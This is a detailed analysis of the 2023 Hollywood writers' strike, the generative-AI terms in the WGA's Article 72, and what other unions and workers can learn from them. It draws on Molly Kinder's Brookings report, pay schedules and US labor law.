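# Molly Kinder on the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike as a model for worker power over AI

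## Kinder's report and the strike it studies

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union that represents about 11,500 US film and television writers, struck against the Hollywood studios for 148 days. The strike was one of the first large labor disputes over generative AI, which learns patterns from data and produces new text, images or other content. The contract that ended the strike limits how studios can use the technology. In April 2024 Molly Kinder, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a case study of the strike, *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI*. She argued that the writers had won a remarkable victory and that their contract offers other workers a blueprint, although few of those workers have the writers' advantages.

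### The report and its method

Kinder studies labor policy. She told Platformer in *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* that she wrote about grocery and care workers during the pandemic and later led a Brookings project on how generative AI is changing work. She left in 2026 to run a new organization on AI and jobs, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Enough Debate about the AI Jobpocalypse* (2026).

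Brookings Metro, a Brookings research program, published her study of the writers on April 12, 2024, with money from the philanthropic organization Omidyar Network. The study opened a series on occupations that generative AI will probably disrupt. Kinder interviewed six writers between November 4, 2023, and January 16, 2024: Raphael Bob-Waksberg, who created *BoJack Horseman*; the television writers Danny Tolli, Leah Folta and Jackie Penn; the screenwriter Cheryl Guerriero; and David A. Goodman, a former president of the union who co-chaired its negotiating committee during the strike. Five of them speak at greater length in a companion piece, Brookings' *Five Hollywood writers discuss AI’s impact on their careers* (2024).

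These interviews are good evidence of what writers feared and why they stayed out for five months, and Goodman can also describe firsthand how AI got onto the union's agenda. But all six interviewees were on the same side of the dispute. Kinder thanks Folta for introducing her to many of the others and Goodman for comments on her draft. She lists no interview with anyone from a studio, and the one executive she quotes had spoken anonymously to the press. She also finished interviewing less than four months after the strike ended, too early to know whether the studios would keep to the new terms or whether those terms would save any jobs. Her report is therefore much stronger on how the writers won their contract than on what the contract did for them.

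### How writers earn a living and how they bargain

Writers in the film and video industry earned $136,690 on average in 2022, compared with $61,900 across all US occupations. But their income is often unstable. Most writers move from job to job like independent contractors, go through gaps between shows, and write some scripts that nobody buys.

In film, studios pay writers by the piece. When Kinder wrote, the union minimum for an original screenplay on a high-budget film was just over $160,000, and the minimum for a rewrite was a little more than a quarter of that. In television, studios pay writers by the week for the length of a season. The lowest-ranked union member on a show, the staff writer, earned at least $4,362 a week, and a writer-producer could earn about twice that. Writers also receive residuals, which are payments for the reuse of a show or film, such as in reruns. Goodman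 told Kinder that residual checks had carried his family through spells without work. Writers get health insurance through the union, but they have to earn enough to keep it.

The union negotiates these minimums with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for more than 350 producers, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon. Their contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), normally runs for three years. This is called sectoral bargaining because one negotiation sets terms for the whole industry, whereas most American unions negotiate with a single employer. Established writers can negotiate well above the MBA's minimums.

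Streaming had already cut into writers' pay before they began to worry about AI. By 2023 half of television writers were working for minimum pay, up from a third in the 2013–14 season, and Kinder puts much of the blame on streaming. A network comedy such as *Seinfeld* ran to 22 episodes a season and gave its writers at least 40 weeks of work, while a streaming series such as *Bridgerton* has eight episodes. Some studios had cut the writers' room, the group that plans and writes a series together, from about a dozen people to three or four. Streaming services also tend to keep their shows on their own platforms indefinitely, so there are fewer resales to generate residuals.

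### What the writers feared

Kinder reports that her colleague Mark Muro, using data from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, scored writers and authors as 100% exposed to generative AI. A separate category of poets, lyricists and creative writers, which sounds closer to screenwriting, scored 88%. Exposure here means the share of an occupation's tasks on which AI could save at least half the time. A worker who saves time might produce more, earn more or lose the job, and Kinder is explicit that a high score does not predict which. She still made this distinction in a podcast from Brookings (2025), where she reported no sign of a "jobs apocalypse" almost three years after ChatGPT's release but said that AI could disrupt many white-collar jobs over time.

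The writers' most basic fear was that AI would replace them. A studio could train a model on the scripts it owns from a long-running series and have the model draft the next episode. This is easiest to imagine for a formulaic show with settled characters, such as *Law & Order*. Kinder judged in early 2024 that AI could already produce a whole script, though a crude one. The crudeness did not reassure the people she interviewed. Folta thought AI did not have to be as good as a person, because companies only had to see it as a way to pay people less.

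Even writers who kept their jobs might end up polishing machine drafts. If software produces the first draft and a human only rewrites it, a film writer's minimum pay falls by almost three-quarters. Tolli worried that a 20-week television job could shrink to two weeks, or to a few days at a day rate. With earnings that low, many writers would struggle to qualify for health insurance.

The third fear was that AI would cut off the path into the profession. People learn television writing on the job, starting as assistants or staff writers and rising over several seasons to showrunner, the person in charge of a series. If a studio no longer needs a full room, Tolli argued, it will keep the showrunners and train nobody to succeed them. Kinder extends the point to the assistants who take notes and type up changes. These chores seem easy to automate, but they also let beginners enter the industry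 and see how a show works. The junior ranks were also where Hollywood had diversified most. In 2020 women and people of color made up more than 80% of entry-level staff writers but only about a third of executive producers.

Kinder allows that writers might benefit from AI, which can help with research, outlines and summaries, but she doubts that the best writers would gain much. She cites a 2023 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI improved the work of less creative writers and made no measurable difference to that of highly creative ones. If that result carries over to Hollywood, AI would reduce professionals' advantage over amateurs.

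### From a late demand to a contract

When the union's leaders began setting priorities for the next contract at the end of 2022, AI was not on the list. A few board members were worried, but Folta remembers the subject as close to science fiction, a concern only of a fringe. ChatGPT had just come out. Over the following months, writers tried it, were impressed, and began to ask what a better version might do. According to Goodman, the union realized in late winter and early spring, as negotiations were getting under way, that it would have to deal with AI in this contract.

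A summary of the talks by the WGA (2023), dated May 1, sets out what it asked for on projects under the MBA:

- AI may not write or rewrite literary material, the contract's term for the writing it covers, such as stories, treatments and scripts.
- AI output may not serve as source material, meaning earlier material on which a script is based. Source material affects who receives which writing credit.
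- Nobody may use material written under the MBA to train AI.

The wording relies on definitions already in the contract. August (2023), a member of the negotiating committee, explained in *My history with AI* that both terms have specific meanings in the MBA, and that keeping AI text outside them would stop companies from using AI to write or rewrite guild members' work.

These demands address the first two fears fairly directly. They do less for junior writers, whose protection lay mostly in separate staffing proposals. The union wanted a minimum number of writers on every series. This minimum would rise with the number of episodes, up to twelve writers.

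The studios made no counteroffer on staffing, and the two sides were far apart on money. The union's proposals were worth about $429 million a year to writers, and the studios' offer about $86 million. The studios also rejected the AI demands, offering annual meetings to discuss advances in technology instead. Coyle (2023), in *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles*, reported that they thought it was too early to write rules on AI and preferred to wait until the next contract, in 2026. Kinder believes that rejecting the AI demands backfired. Writers took it as a sign that the studios had plans for the technology, and AI went from one issue among many to the one that united the membership. Penn told her that waiting another three years would have been too late.

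The members voted almost unanimously to authorize a strike, and it began on May 2. It was hard on them. Folta could not work, and she had until June 30 to earn enough to keep her health insurance. In mid-July the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike, with its own demands about AI. Writers and actors had not been on strike together since 1960.

Kinder's account moves quickly from here to September, but the studios had shifted on AI before then. On August 11, after 102 days, the AMPTP made its first counteroffer of the strike. It published the details, including terms on generative AI, on August 22 in *Proposed Package Addresses WGA’s Most Significant Priorities* (2023). Screen Daily reported that under the proposal, the use of AI material would not harm a writer's pay, credit or separated rights. (Separated rights are certain rights and payments that the contract reserves for the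 writer of original material even though the company owns the copyright.) In its *Negotiations Update 8-24-23* (2023), the WGA acknowledged "movement" on AI but complained that the companies still refused to regulate the use of members' work for training. The AMPTP said in a later statement that the two sides were close on AI and that the union had not replied when asked what gaps remained. It named compulsory staffing as the issue on which the union would not compromise.

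Each side was arguing its own case, but they agree that by late August the studios had accepted some contract terms on AI. That makes it harder to attribute the last month of the strike to AI alone. The union's letter also corrects Kinder's date for the first in-person meeting between studio bosses and union leaders. She puts it in mid-September, but the letter describes a meeting with four chief executives on August 22. The executives presented the August 11 offer as the basis for the only deal they would make, and the AMPTP released the offer publicly 20 minutes after the meeting ended.

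The talks that settled the strike began on September 20, with the heads of Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Universal and Netflix attending in person, according to Fortune (2023). Coyle reported that AI was still a sticking point in the final week, partly because the technology was changing so fast that neither side could be sure what it was agreeing to. The two sides reached a tentative agreement within days, and the strike ended on September 26. Stiehm and Cullen (2023), the presidents of the union's two branches, announced in *2023 MBA Ratified* that members had approved the contract by 8,435 votes to 90. It would run until May 1, 2026.

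The WGA estimated in *What We Won* that the whole package was worth $233 million a year, a little over two-fifths of the way from the studios' offer to the union's demand. On AI, the union got most of what it had asked for about writing and source material but left the question of training open. It also won staffing minimums, though lower than it had asked for. For a season of eight episodes, it had asked for seven writers, four of them writer-producers, and got five, three of them writer-producers. For a season of six episodes or fewer, all three guaranteed places go to writer-producers, so none is reserved for a beginner.

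### Why Kinder calls it a victory, and her five lessons

Kinder calls the result "remarkable" partly because it was so unlikely. Within a year, a union that had not planned to raise AI won terms on it from employers who had refused to bargain over it. She describes the terms as the first of their kind in any collective bargaining agreement. As she reads them, writers decide whether and how to use AI, and they keep full credit and pay when it plays a part. She also thinks the result shows that workers with enough power can influence AI's effects on work, which people often discuss as if they were already settled.

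Opinion at the time was more divided, and Coyle collected some of it. Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology, hoped the deal would become a model for other creative industries. The media executive Barry Diller thought the writers had spent months on a paragraph that protected nobody. Robert Atkinson, who runs a technology policy think tank, worried instead that limits on productive tools lead to stagnation.

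Kinder draws five lessons for other unions and for workers in exposed occupations:

1. The agreement is a precedent and a blueprint. It proves that a union can bring an employer to the table over AI. Other unions can point to it when an employer refuses to talk, and they can borrow its specific protections.
2. The writers set out to shape the use of AI and did not try to ban it. Kinder considers this instrumental to their success. Bob-Waksberg told her that writers had no wish to stop innovation, but that workers needed to "hold the keys."
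3. Secure terms leave room for experiments led by workers. Writers who know that their pay and credit are safe may be more willing to try the tools and find good uses for them. Kinder expects employers to benefit as well, and she refers to research in which new technology works out better when the people who will use it help to design and introduce it.
4. The union acted early. It wrote its demands within months of ChatGPT's release, before studios had built the technology into their work. Kinder notes that the Communications Workers of America published its own principles on AI a few months after the writers' deal.
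5. Talks should continue between contracts. The studios agreed to meet the union twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use generative AI and how they intend to use it. Kinder urges the writers to use these meetings to prepare for the next negotiation well before it starts.

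## Deciding what to ask for: the writers' terms on AI

Kinder's first lesson is that other unions can borrow the writers' protections. They need the exact wording, because some well-known summaries of the deal describe stronger protections than the contract contains. The WGA (2023) and the AMPTP set out the terms in a Memorandum of Agreement dated September 25, 2023. It amends the 2020 MBA, which the WGA also publishes, and adds Article 72, on generative AI, in seven paragraphs labeled A to G. Many of the terms in Article 72 get their meaning from the 2020 contract.

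### What counts as AI and what counts as writing

Paragraph A defines generative AI as AI that learns from data and produces content. It names ChatGPT, Llama, Midjourney and Dall-E only as examples, so the definition should still apply after those products are gone. The definition excludes "traditional AI", such as the software behind computer-generated imagery and visual effects, and programs that do operational or analytical work.

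Under paragraph B, neither kind of AI is a person, so neither can be a "writer" or a "professional writer". Roughly, a writer in the MBA is someone a company employs to write or revise literary material, and a professional writer is someone with a track record, which can be a single screen credit, who sells a company unpublished work. Under paragraph B, AI-produced text is therefore not literary material. The 2020 contract's list of literary material includes dialogue, plots and outlines, but text resembling any of these does not count if an AI program produced it.

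Article 72 does not ban AI from writing scripts, although the union's first summary of the deal stated that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". Paragraph B only classifies AI text, and paragraph C assumes that studios will sometimes generate scripts and hand them to writers. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) prints the union's summary just above the contract text, and HR Dive attributed the union's line to the MBA itself. The WGA's *2023 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* is more accurate and warns readers that the memorandum prevails wherever the two differ.

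### Pay, credit and rights when a studio supplies the draft

Most of the protection is in paragraph C. It applies when a company gives a writer AI text that nobody has published or exploited before and instructs the writer to use it as the basis for literary material. In that case:

1. The company must tell the writer that AI produced the text.
2. The text does not count as assigned material. Assigned material is existing work, such as a novel, play, treatment or story, that a company gives a writer to work from. A screenwriter on minimum pay who receives none is owed an extra fee.
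3. The text does not count as source material, so it cannot affect who receives which writing credit.
4. The text cannot disqualify the writer from separated rights. In film, the MBA's article on these rights covers payments for sequels and the writer's right to reacquire a script, among other things.

Paragraph C also applies when a writer uses AI with the company's consent. The resulting script is literary material, just as if the writer had used no AI. A writer who uses AI in secret cannot rely on that provision, and a studio might argue that parts of the script are not literary material.

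Because the restriction covers only unpublished text, a studio could publish an AI story online and then assign it to a writer as though it were a novel. The companies therefore promise not to publish or exploit AI text "for the purposes of evading this provision". To enforce that promise, the union would have to show the studio's purpose. The promise also does not cover an AI-written novel that an unrelated person has published, so a studio could apparently buy the rights and assign it like any other novel.

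The contract requires less disclosure than the union's summary says it does. According to the WGA, a company must disclose whether any material it gives a writer was generated by AI or incorporates AI text. In the memorandum, the duty to disclose depends on the same conditions as the rest of paragraph C. Read literally, it does not cover AI text that is already published, or AI notes that a studio gives a writer without telling them to base a script on the notes. A union that wants the broader protection would do better to copy the wording of the summary than that of the contract.

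### Who decides whether to use AI

In her Brookings report, Kinder writes that it is "up to the writers whether and how they use generative AI". But Paragraph D requires a writer to get the company's consent before using AI and to follow the company's AI policies, which may cover ethics, privacy, security or copyright. The company can reject any use of AI. Its policies also apply to scripts it buys from professional writers.

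Conversely, Paragraph E bars a company from requiring a writer, as a condition of employment, to use a program such as ChatGPT that generates what would be literary material if a person had written it. The company may still require programs that do not generate written material, such as a plagiarism detector. The paragraph does not clearly cover programs that write something other than literary material, such as research notes.

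Together these paragraphs give each side a veto over the writer's use of AI tools. The writer's veto is limited, because if a writer refuses to run ChatGPT, the studio can run it and instruct the writer to rewrite the output. The writer can then accept the job, with the pay and credit guaranteed by paragraph C, or turn it down.

This also weakens Kinder's third lesson, that secure terms leave room for experiments led by workers. Writers can experiment only if the studio agrees, a condition the WGA states on its *Artificial Intelligence* page for members.

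### Training, meetings and the original demands

Paragraph F leaves unresolved whether scripts can be used to train AI. Both sides acknowledge that the law is uncertain and reserve their rights. The paragraph gives the example of writers who have kept certain rights under the MBA's television rules. Nothing in Article 72 stops these writers, or the union acting for them, from arguing that those rights cover AI training, but they would still have to win that argument.

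Paragraph G provides for the twice-yearly meetings on AI that Kinder urges the writers to use, and makes them subject to confidentiality agreements. These meetings go further than the annual talks about technology that the studios offered in May, but they give the union no power to block anything. The union keeps its right under federal labor law to seek the information it needs to enforce Article 72.

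A WGA table compares the union's May demands with the final terms. Of the three AI demands described earlier, the union clearly won the one on source material, at least for unpublished text, but did not win the ban on training. The result on writing and rewriting is harder to judge, because the union asked for a prohibition and got a rule on pay. A studio may generate a script, but it may not use that script to pay a writer less than the minimum for a first writer. The union also won disclosure requirements and a ban on requiring writers to use AI, neither of which appears in its short list of May demands.

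### What the pay rule is worth

In an example in Article 72, a company gives Writer A an unpublished AI-generated screenplay, assigns no other material, and tells the writer to rewrite it. Without Article 72, the company could have tried to pay the minimum for a rewrite. Instead it must pay the minimum for a screenplay without a treatment (a version of the story that serves as the basis for a screenplay), plus the extra fee for having no assigned material.

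The amounts below are for high-budget films, which the MBA defines as those costing $5 million or more. They come from the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* and *2026 Schedule of Minimums*.

| Minimum payment | September 2023 to May 2024 | May 2026 to May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Screenplay without treatment | $95,951 | $103,822 |
| Extra fee when there is no assigned material | $21,328 | $23,077 |
| **Total for working from an AI screenplay** | **$117,279** | **$126,899** |
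| Ordinary rewrite | $42,653 | $46,152 |
| **Saving that the studio loses** | **$74,626** | **$80,747** |

The AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) give the same 2026 amounts and number the fees as the example does, so the two sides agree on the rates. For a low-budget film in 2026, the lost saving is $31,717. (The 2026 contract also has a higher fee for a "page-one rewrite", but only if the writer's own contract uses that term.)

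The total equals what the union's schedule lists for an original screenplay without a treatment, so the AI draft doesn't affect the writer's minimum. If the company later hires Writer B to revise Writer A's version, Writer B gets the ordinary rewrite fee, and Writer A's script counts when the credits are decided.

The example covers a rewrite, which in the MBA means significant changes to the plot, story line or relationships between characters. A studio might instead ask for a polish, which is limited to changes in dialogue, narration or action and paid only $21,328 in the first period. The union's advice that the writer "would be treated as the first writer" suggests that the same logic applies to a polish. If so, the saving the studio loses would rise to $95,951.

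Kinder bases her argument about incentives on this rule. She reasons that because a studio must pay the same whether or not it supplies an AI draft, it will use AI when that might improve the film or show, not simply to cut labor costs. The example supports her up to a point, since paying for a rewrite would have cut the writer's minimum by 64%, and Article 72 eliminates that saving.

But even at minimum pay, how much a studio saves by using AI depends on what it would otherwise have bought. A studio that commissioned both a treatment and an original screenplay in the first period owed at least $160,084. If it generates a screenplay and has a writer rework it, it owes $117,279, or $42,805 less. The studio could have skipped the treatment without AI too, but that is easier when it already has a full draft.

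### Where a studio can still save money

A bigger problem for Kinder's argument is that Article 72 protects only minimum pay, and established screenwriters often earn far more. The higher a writer's usual fee, the smaller the share of it the rule protects. Suppose a writer usually charges $400,000 for an original screenplay, and a studio offers $200,000 to rework an AI draft. The offer is well above the $117,279 minimum, so the studio can save $200,000 without breaking the rule. Whether the writer accepts depends on the writer's own bargaining power.

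Television is harder to protect because much of the pay depends on time worked. Article 72 does help with fees for individual scripts. In its second example, a company supplies an AI-generated story and asks for a teleplay (a television script). The company must pay the minimum for a story and teleplay together. For an hour-long network episode in prime time, that is $47,460 at the WGA's 2026 rates, compared with $31,225 for the teleplay alone.

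But writers on a show's staff also earn a weekly wage, and paragraph C doesn't preserve the number of weeks they work. If AI helps them finish sooner, the studio can stop paying them sooner, whereas a screenwriter on a flat fee would still get the whole fee.

The union had tried to prevent this with a separate demand for at least three weeks of work per episode, or 24 weeks for an eight-episode season. According to the WGA, it won a guarantee of 20 weeks or the length of the writers' room, whichever is shorter. A studio can therefore meet the guarantee by running a shorter room.

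Higher rates for short jobs make up some of the difference. In the first year of the contract, the WGA listed a weekly minimum of $8,524 for a writer-producer hired for 20 weeks or more, and $11,371 for one hired for up to nine weeks. A 20-week job would cost the studio $170,480 and a nine-week job $102,339, so the shorter job still saves the studio $68,141 per writer-producer. Tolli feared that a 20-week job could shrink to two weeks, which would pay $22,742 at the short-job rate.

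Article 72 does not set the number of writers either. That depends on the staffing minimums, so a studio can use AI to help cut a room of twelve writers to the five the contract requires for an eight-episode season. The studio does not need a room if one writer writes every episode, and AI may make that workload more manageable. The staffing rules also do not apply to series made for free, ad-supported streaming services.

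Paragraph C works because film writers have a price for each stage of a script, so the union could stop AI text from moving a writer to a lower-paid stage. Most employees earn an hourly wage or a salary instead, and a rule about who wrote the first draft would not protect a customer service agent or a paralegal from shorter hours or a layoff. Unions representing such workers would probably do better to copy the staffing and duration terms, on which the writers got much less than they had asked for.

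The last gap is that Paragraph C takes effect only when a writer is involved. If a studio generates a film script and never gives it to a writer, nothing in Article 72 requires the studio to pay anyone for writing. This gap is mainly in film, because a television series covered by the staffing rules would still need at least one writer.

A generated script would probably need changes, but the WGA's 2020 contract lets people who are not employed as writers make some of them. They may cut a script for time and make minor adjustments to dialogue during filming. A film's director may also change dialogue, narration or action, as long as the plot, story line and relationships between characters stay largely the same. Companies promise in the television rules, but not in the equivalent film rules, that they won't use such exceptions to avoid employing writers.

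A studio could also buy a screenplay from a person and have AI rewrite it, which would save the $42,653 minimum for a second writer. The union's original demand would have prohibited this because it covered rewriting as well as writing, but Article 72 does not prohibit it. Studios do have another reason to keep people involved, since the US Copyright Office does not consider work without a human author eligible for copyright. However, the government could change that policy without the union's agreement.

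## Getting an employer to agree: what helped the writers and who else has it

A union that copies the writers' wording still has to get an employer to sign it. In her Brookings report, Kinder gives six reasons the studios signed in 2023, and she concedes that the writers' circumstances were close to a best case. Call-center workers, paralegals and programmers, whose jobs she also considers exposed to AI, have few of these advantages.

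### Allies, public sympathy and hardship

Other unions did much to strengthen the strike. Members of the crew union IATSE and Teamsters Local 399 joined coordinated actions to shut down productions. When the actors struck in July, they stopped filming of popular shows and delayed major film releases. The writers could not have done this so quickly alone, because studios can keep shooting scripts they already have. Like the writers, the actors bargained with the AMPTP, and their contract expired only two months after the writers' contract.

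Call-center workers at a telephone company might get similar help if its technicians also have a union. Paralegals would need the lawyers to stop work, and programmers rarely have a union. Federal law also generally bars unions from striking to pressure an employer they have no dispute with.

The public mood helped too. Autoworkers, baristas, health workers and journalists also had disputes in 2023, and Kinder thinks the writers benefited from a wider anger about inequality after the pandemic. She suggests that at another time, people might have seen the writers as an elite group asking for more money. The public mood may help other workers even more now. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) averages several polls and reports that about three-quarters of surveyed adults fear AI will lead to job losses.

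The writers were good at turning that mood into support. They posted jokes and videos from the picket lines and contrasted executives' complaints with executives' pay. In an August 2023 Gallup poll, 72% of respondents supported the writers and 19% the studios. Kinder doesn't show that public support influenced the studios, and the lost production probably mattered more. Call-center workers, paralegals and programmers would find it harder to win such support, since few people could name anything they have made.

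Kinder's point about hardship is the least convincing of the six. An anonymous executive told the press that the studios meant to wait until writers started losing their homes, which angered the writers and won them sympathy. Many writers were also used to gaps between jobs, so they knew how to get through a long strike. But hardship ends many strikes, and it would have explained a defeat just as well. Call-center workers often have low pay and lack the writers' practice at finding second jobs, while programmers may have savings but less of a grievance.

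### Copyright and the difficulty of replacing writers

Kinder thinks the Copyright Office's requirement of a human author also helped the writers. A federal appeals court confirmed that requirement in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about an image whose owner had listed an AI system as its sole author. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the output. People can still claim copyright in what they add themselves, for example by rewriting an AI text or selecting and arranging parts of it.

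If a studio filmed an AI script unchanged, it could not use copyright to stop a competitor from copying the AI-written dialogue, though it would still have rights in the human contributions to the film, such as the direction. Studios therefore have a financial reason to involve human writers, and Kinder argues that this made it easier for them to accept the union's terms.

However, this shared interest covers only part of what the writers wanted. A studio can get a copyright in the new material if one person substantially rewrites an AI draft, regardless of what that person earns or how many colleagues the studio employs. Copyright helps explain why the studios agreed that AI is not a writer, but it does little to explain why they agreed to the rules on pay.

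Kinder believes that most other exposed workers lack even this much common ground with their employers. Companies do not sell their customer-service calls, and clients pay law firms for advice and results, regardless of who owns the text of a brief. She includes programmers in this group, but they are a partial exception because software companies rely on copyright and so have some reason to keep people involved in writing code. These companies need copyright less than studios do because they can run software on their own servers and keep the code secret.

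The writers' most basic advantage was that studios still needed them. Bob-Waksberg told Kinder that studios would choose writers over machines only because the machines weren't good enough, so the union had to use its power while it lasted. Other workers may already have less time. *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work* (Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI customer-service agents were commonplace by 2024. Brookings reports that Meta laid off 8,000 employees in May 2026 and cited its shift to AI. Some observers suspect that technology companies blame AI for layoffs when the real reason is that they hired too many people. Even if they are right, such layoffs make an employer's threat to replace its staff more believable.

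### Could the studios refuse to bargain over AI?

Federal labor law is less settled on whether employers can refuse to bargain over AI than Kinder suggests. She writes that the studios had a legal right to refuse because the law leaves technology to management.

The National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which are known as mandatory subjects of bargaining. An employer does not have to agree to a union's proposals on these subjects, but it must bargain before changing them. Either side may hold out until the talks reach an impasse, and the union may strike.

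Other lawful matters are permissive subjects. The two sides may discuss them and include them in a binding contract, but neither may insist on them to the point of impasse. The U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981) sets out this distinction and is one of the two leading cases on decisions that eliminate jobs.

The other is *Fibreboard* (1964), in which a manufacturer replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's employees. The Court ruled that the company should have bargained first. The same work continued in the same plant, the company planned no new investment, and it wanted to cut labor costs, which bargaining can address.

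First National Maintenance was a cleaning company that quarreled with a Brooklyn nursing home over its fee, ended the contract and dismissed about 35 workers. The Court ruled that the company did not have to bargain over ending the contract. When a decision eliminates jobs but mainly concerns the scope of the business, the Court held, an employer must bargain only if the benefit of bargaining to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. In a footnote, the Court said that decisions to automate should be judged on the facts of each case.

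The lower courts and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, have since tended to ask whether an employer wanted to save on labor or to change the direction of its business. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled against Regal Cinemas, which had laid off its union projectionists without bargaining over the decision. Regal had waited years after new technology simplified the job, so the court concluded that it was just cutting labor costs.

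A studio that used AI to make the same kind of show with fewer writers would closely resemble the employer in *Fibreboard*. *Securing Workers' Futures* (2024), a law review article, argues that replacing creative workers with AI is equivalent to subcontracting, so it should be a mandatory subject of bargaining. A studio could reply that a script is part of its product's design, and that the U.S. Supreme Court treats product design as a management decision.

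But many of the writers' demands didn't depend on who was right about this. Employers must bargain over wages, including whether a studio may pay less for rewriting an AI draft. They must also bargain over the effects of a decision, such as severance pay, even when they don't have to bargain over the decision itself. The Board applied this rule in 2026 to Forepeak Steel, which had closed its entire business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case: Labor Relations/Refusal to Bargain* (2026).

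If every AI demand had been a permissive subject, as Kinder's reading implies, the writers could not lawfully have struck to win them. Another union would therefore be in a stronger legal position if it presented its demands as terms on pay, hours and workload rather than as demands for control over the technology.

As of early 2026, the Board had not ruled on layoffs caused by AI. Emma May and Britt Paris, researchers at Rutgers who studied the actors' 2023 contract, found that AI's unclear status as a subject of bargaining holds unions back. Some uses of AI are less contentious. A lawyer on a program from Jackson Lewis, a firm that represents employers, said that unionized companies have to bargain over changes such as using AI to evaluate or monitor staff.

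The rules could soon become less favorable to unions. According to OnLabor (2024), the Board decided in December 2024 that an employer may change working conditions on its own only if the union has clearly waived its right to bargain. This protects unions whose contracts don't mention AI. But the Board now has three Republican members and will probably reconsider many Biden-era precedents, according to Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*. Some unions have already withdrawn novel cases for fear of setting a bad precedent.

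Even a clear duty to bargain can take years to enforce. Writers and design analysts who work for Google through the contractor Accenture won certification for their union in 2023. The Board ruled in April 2026 that Google had illegally refused to bargain with them, and Google can now challenge that ruling in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Two months earlier, the Board had declined to give itself the power to make employers compensate workers for such refusals, Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026) reports. The Hollywood writers could pressure the studios by striking, so they did not have to rely on this process.

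### What other unions have won

The Directors Guild of America won contract terms on AI before the writers did, though Kinder claims the writers' were the first in any union contract. The guild settled with the AMPTP in June 2023, a month into the writers' strike. By its own account, the terms confirm that AI is not a person and cannot replace the duties of guild members. Article 72 of the writers' contract also provides that AI is not a person, so the writers may have borrowed from the directors.

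The actors were on strike from July 14 to November 9, 2023, and ratified their contract on December 5. Their union valued the gains at more than $1 billion. The contract's AI terms mainly concern digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of an actor's voice or likeness, and require consent for certain uses. The 2026 contract adds detail on pay, restricts replicas of children, and limits how companies store and transfer replicas, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. The 2026 contract also requires a producer to bargain before giving a human role to a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-generated character. Jackson Lewis describes this as a right to negotiate, so a producer could presumably go ahead if the talks failed.

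Little evidence suggests that the actors used the writers' contract as a model. They had made their own demands before the writers settled, and a rule about who wrote the first draft does not protect an actor's likeness. At most, the writers' deal made it harder for the same studios to argue that AI had no place in a contract. The directors have since taken a third approach. Jackson Lewis reports that their 2026 agreement strengthens their authority over AI footage and creates an employer-funded training program.

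Newsroom unions negotiate with one company at a time, so they are a better test of whether the writers' success can spread. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) describes mixed results. CBS and the small Vermont outlet VTDigger had recently agreed to contracts with AI protections. At ProPublica, union members struck for a day in April 2026, partly over AI. Tyson Evans, an executive there, argued that it was too soon to make commitments about AI in a multiyear contract. The New York Times already has an editorial rule against using generative AI without human review, but it resisted putting the rule in the union's contract because it wanted flexibility.

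The Times and ProPublica were willing to talk about AI, and both offered some protection against digital replicas of staff. They objected to making binding promises, much as the studios had in 2023. Kinder expected other unions to cite the writers' contract when an employer refused to bargain over AI, but that precedent did not settle the argument over binding promises.

The newspaper chain McClatchy provides a rare comparison between workplaces with and without a union. It uses an AI tool to repackage reporters' articles for particular audiences. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, these versions carry the original reporter's name with a note about AI assistance. At the Sacramento Bee, where the union ratified a contract with AI terms in February 2026, reporters withhold their names and the paper credits an editor instead. According to CJR, an executive indicated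 that the company would use reporters' bylines wherever a contract didn't prevent it. So the Bee's contract changed the bylines but didn't stop McClatchy from producing the AI versions. Unions at several of the chain's papers have filed grievances, arguing that it failed to give the advance notice their contracts require for major new technology.

The newsroom demands came after the writers' deal but don't closely resemble it. Screenwriters wanted to keep their credit when a studio used AI, while many reporters want to remove their names from AI text. Both groups have an interest in disclosure.

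Some unions outside the media have won terms that differ more from the writers'. The Culinary Union in Las Vegas won extra severance pay and benefits for workers who lose their jobs to technology, which would suit a call center better than a rule about scripts. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers, won a ban on fully automated equipment. Kinder advises unions to shape technology rather than ban it, but a union with as much power as the dockworkers, who can close ports, can sometimes win a ban.

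### Workers without a union

All of these workers had a union to bargain for them, and Kinder's main caveat is that most workers exposed to AI don't have one. She writes that unions represented 10% of US workers and 6% of private-sector workers in 2023, but those figures are membership rates. Representation is slightly higher because union contracts also cover some people who haven't joined.

The figures have barely changed. In 2025, 5.9% of private-sector workers and 32.9% of public-sector workers belonged to unions, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Data Show Union Membership Stable Despite Challenges* (2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025* reports that unions represented 16.5 million workers that year, or 11.2% of the total. That was 463,000 more than in 2024, but the share rose by only a tenth of a percentage point.

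Kinder and colleagues describe a "great mismatch", in which the industries most exposed to AI have some of the lowest union representation, about 1% in finance. Few unionized workers can bargain across a whole industry, as the writers do. Paralegals would have to win terms from one law firm at a time, and each firm could object that its competitors faced no such limits.

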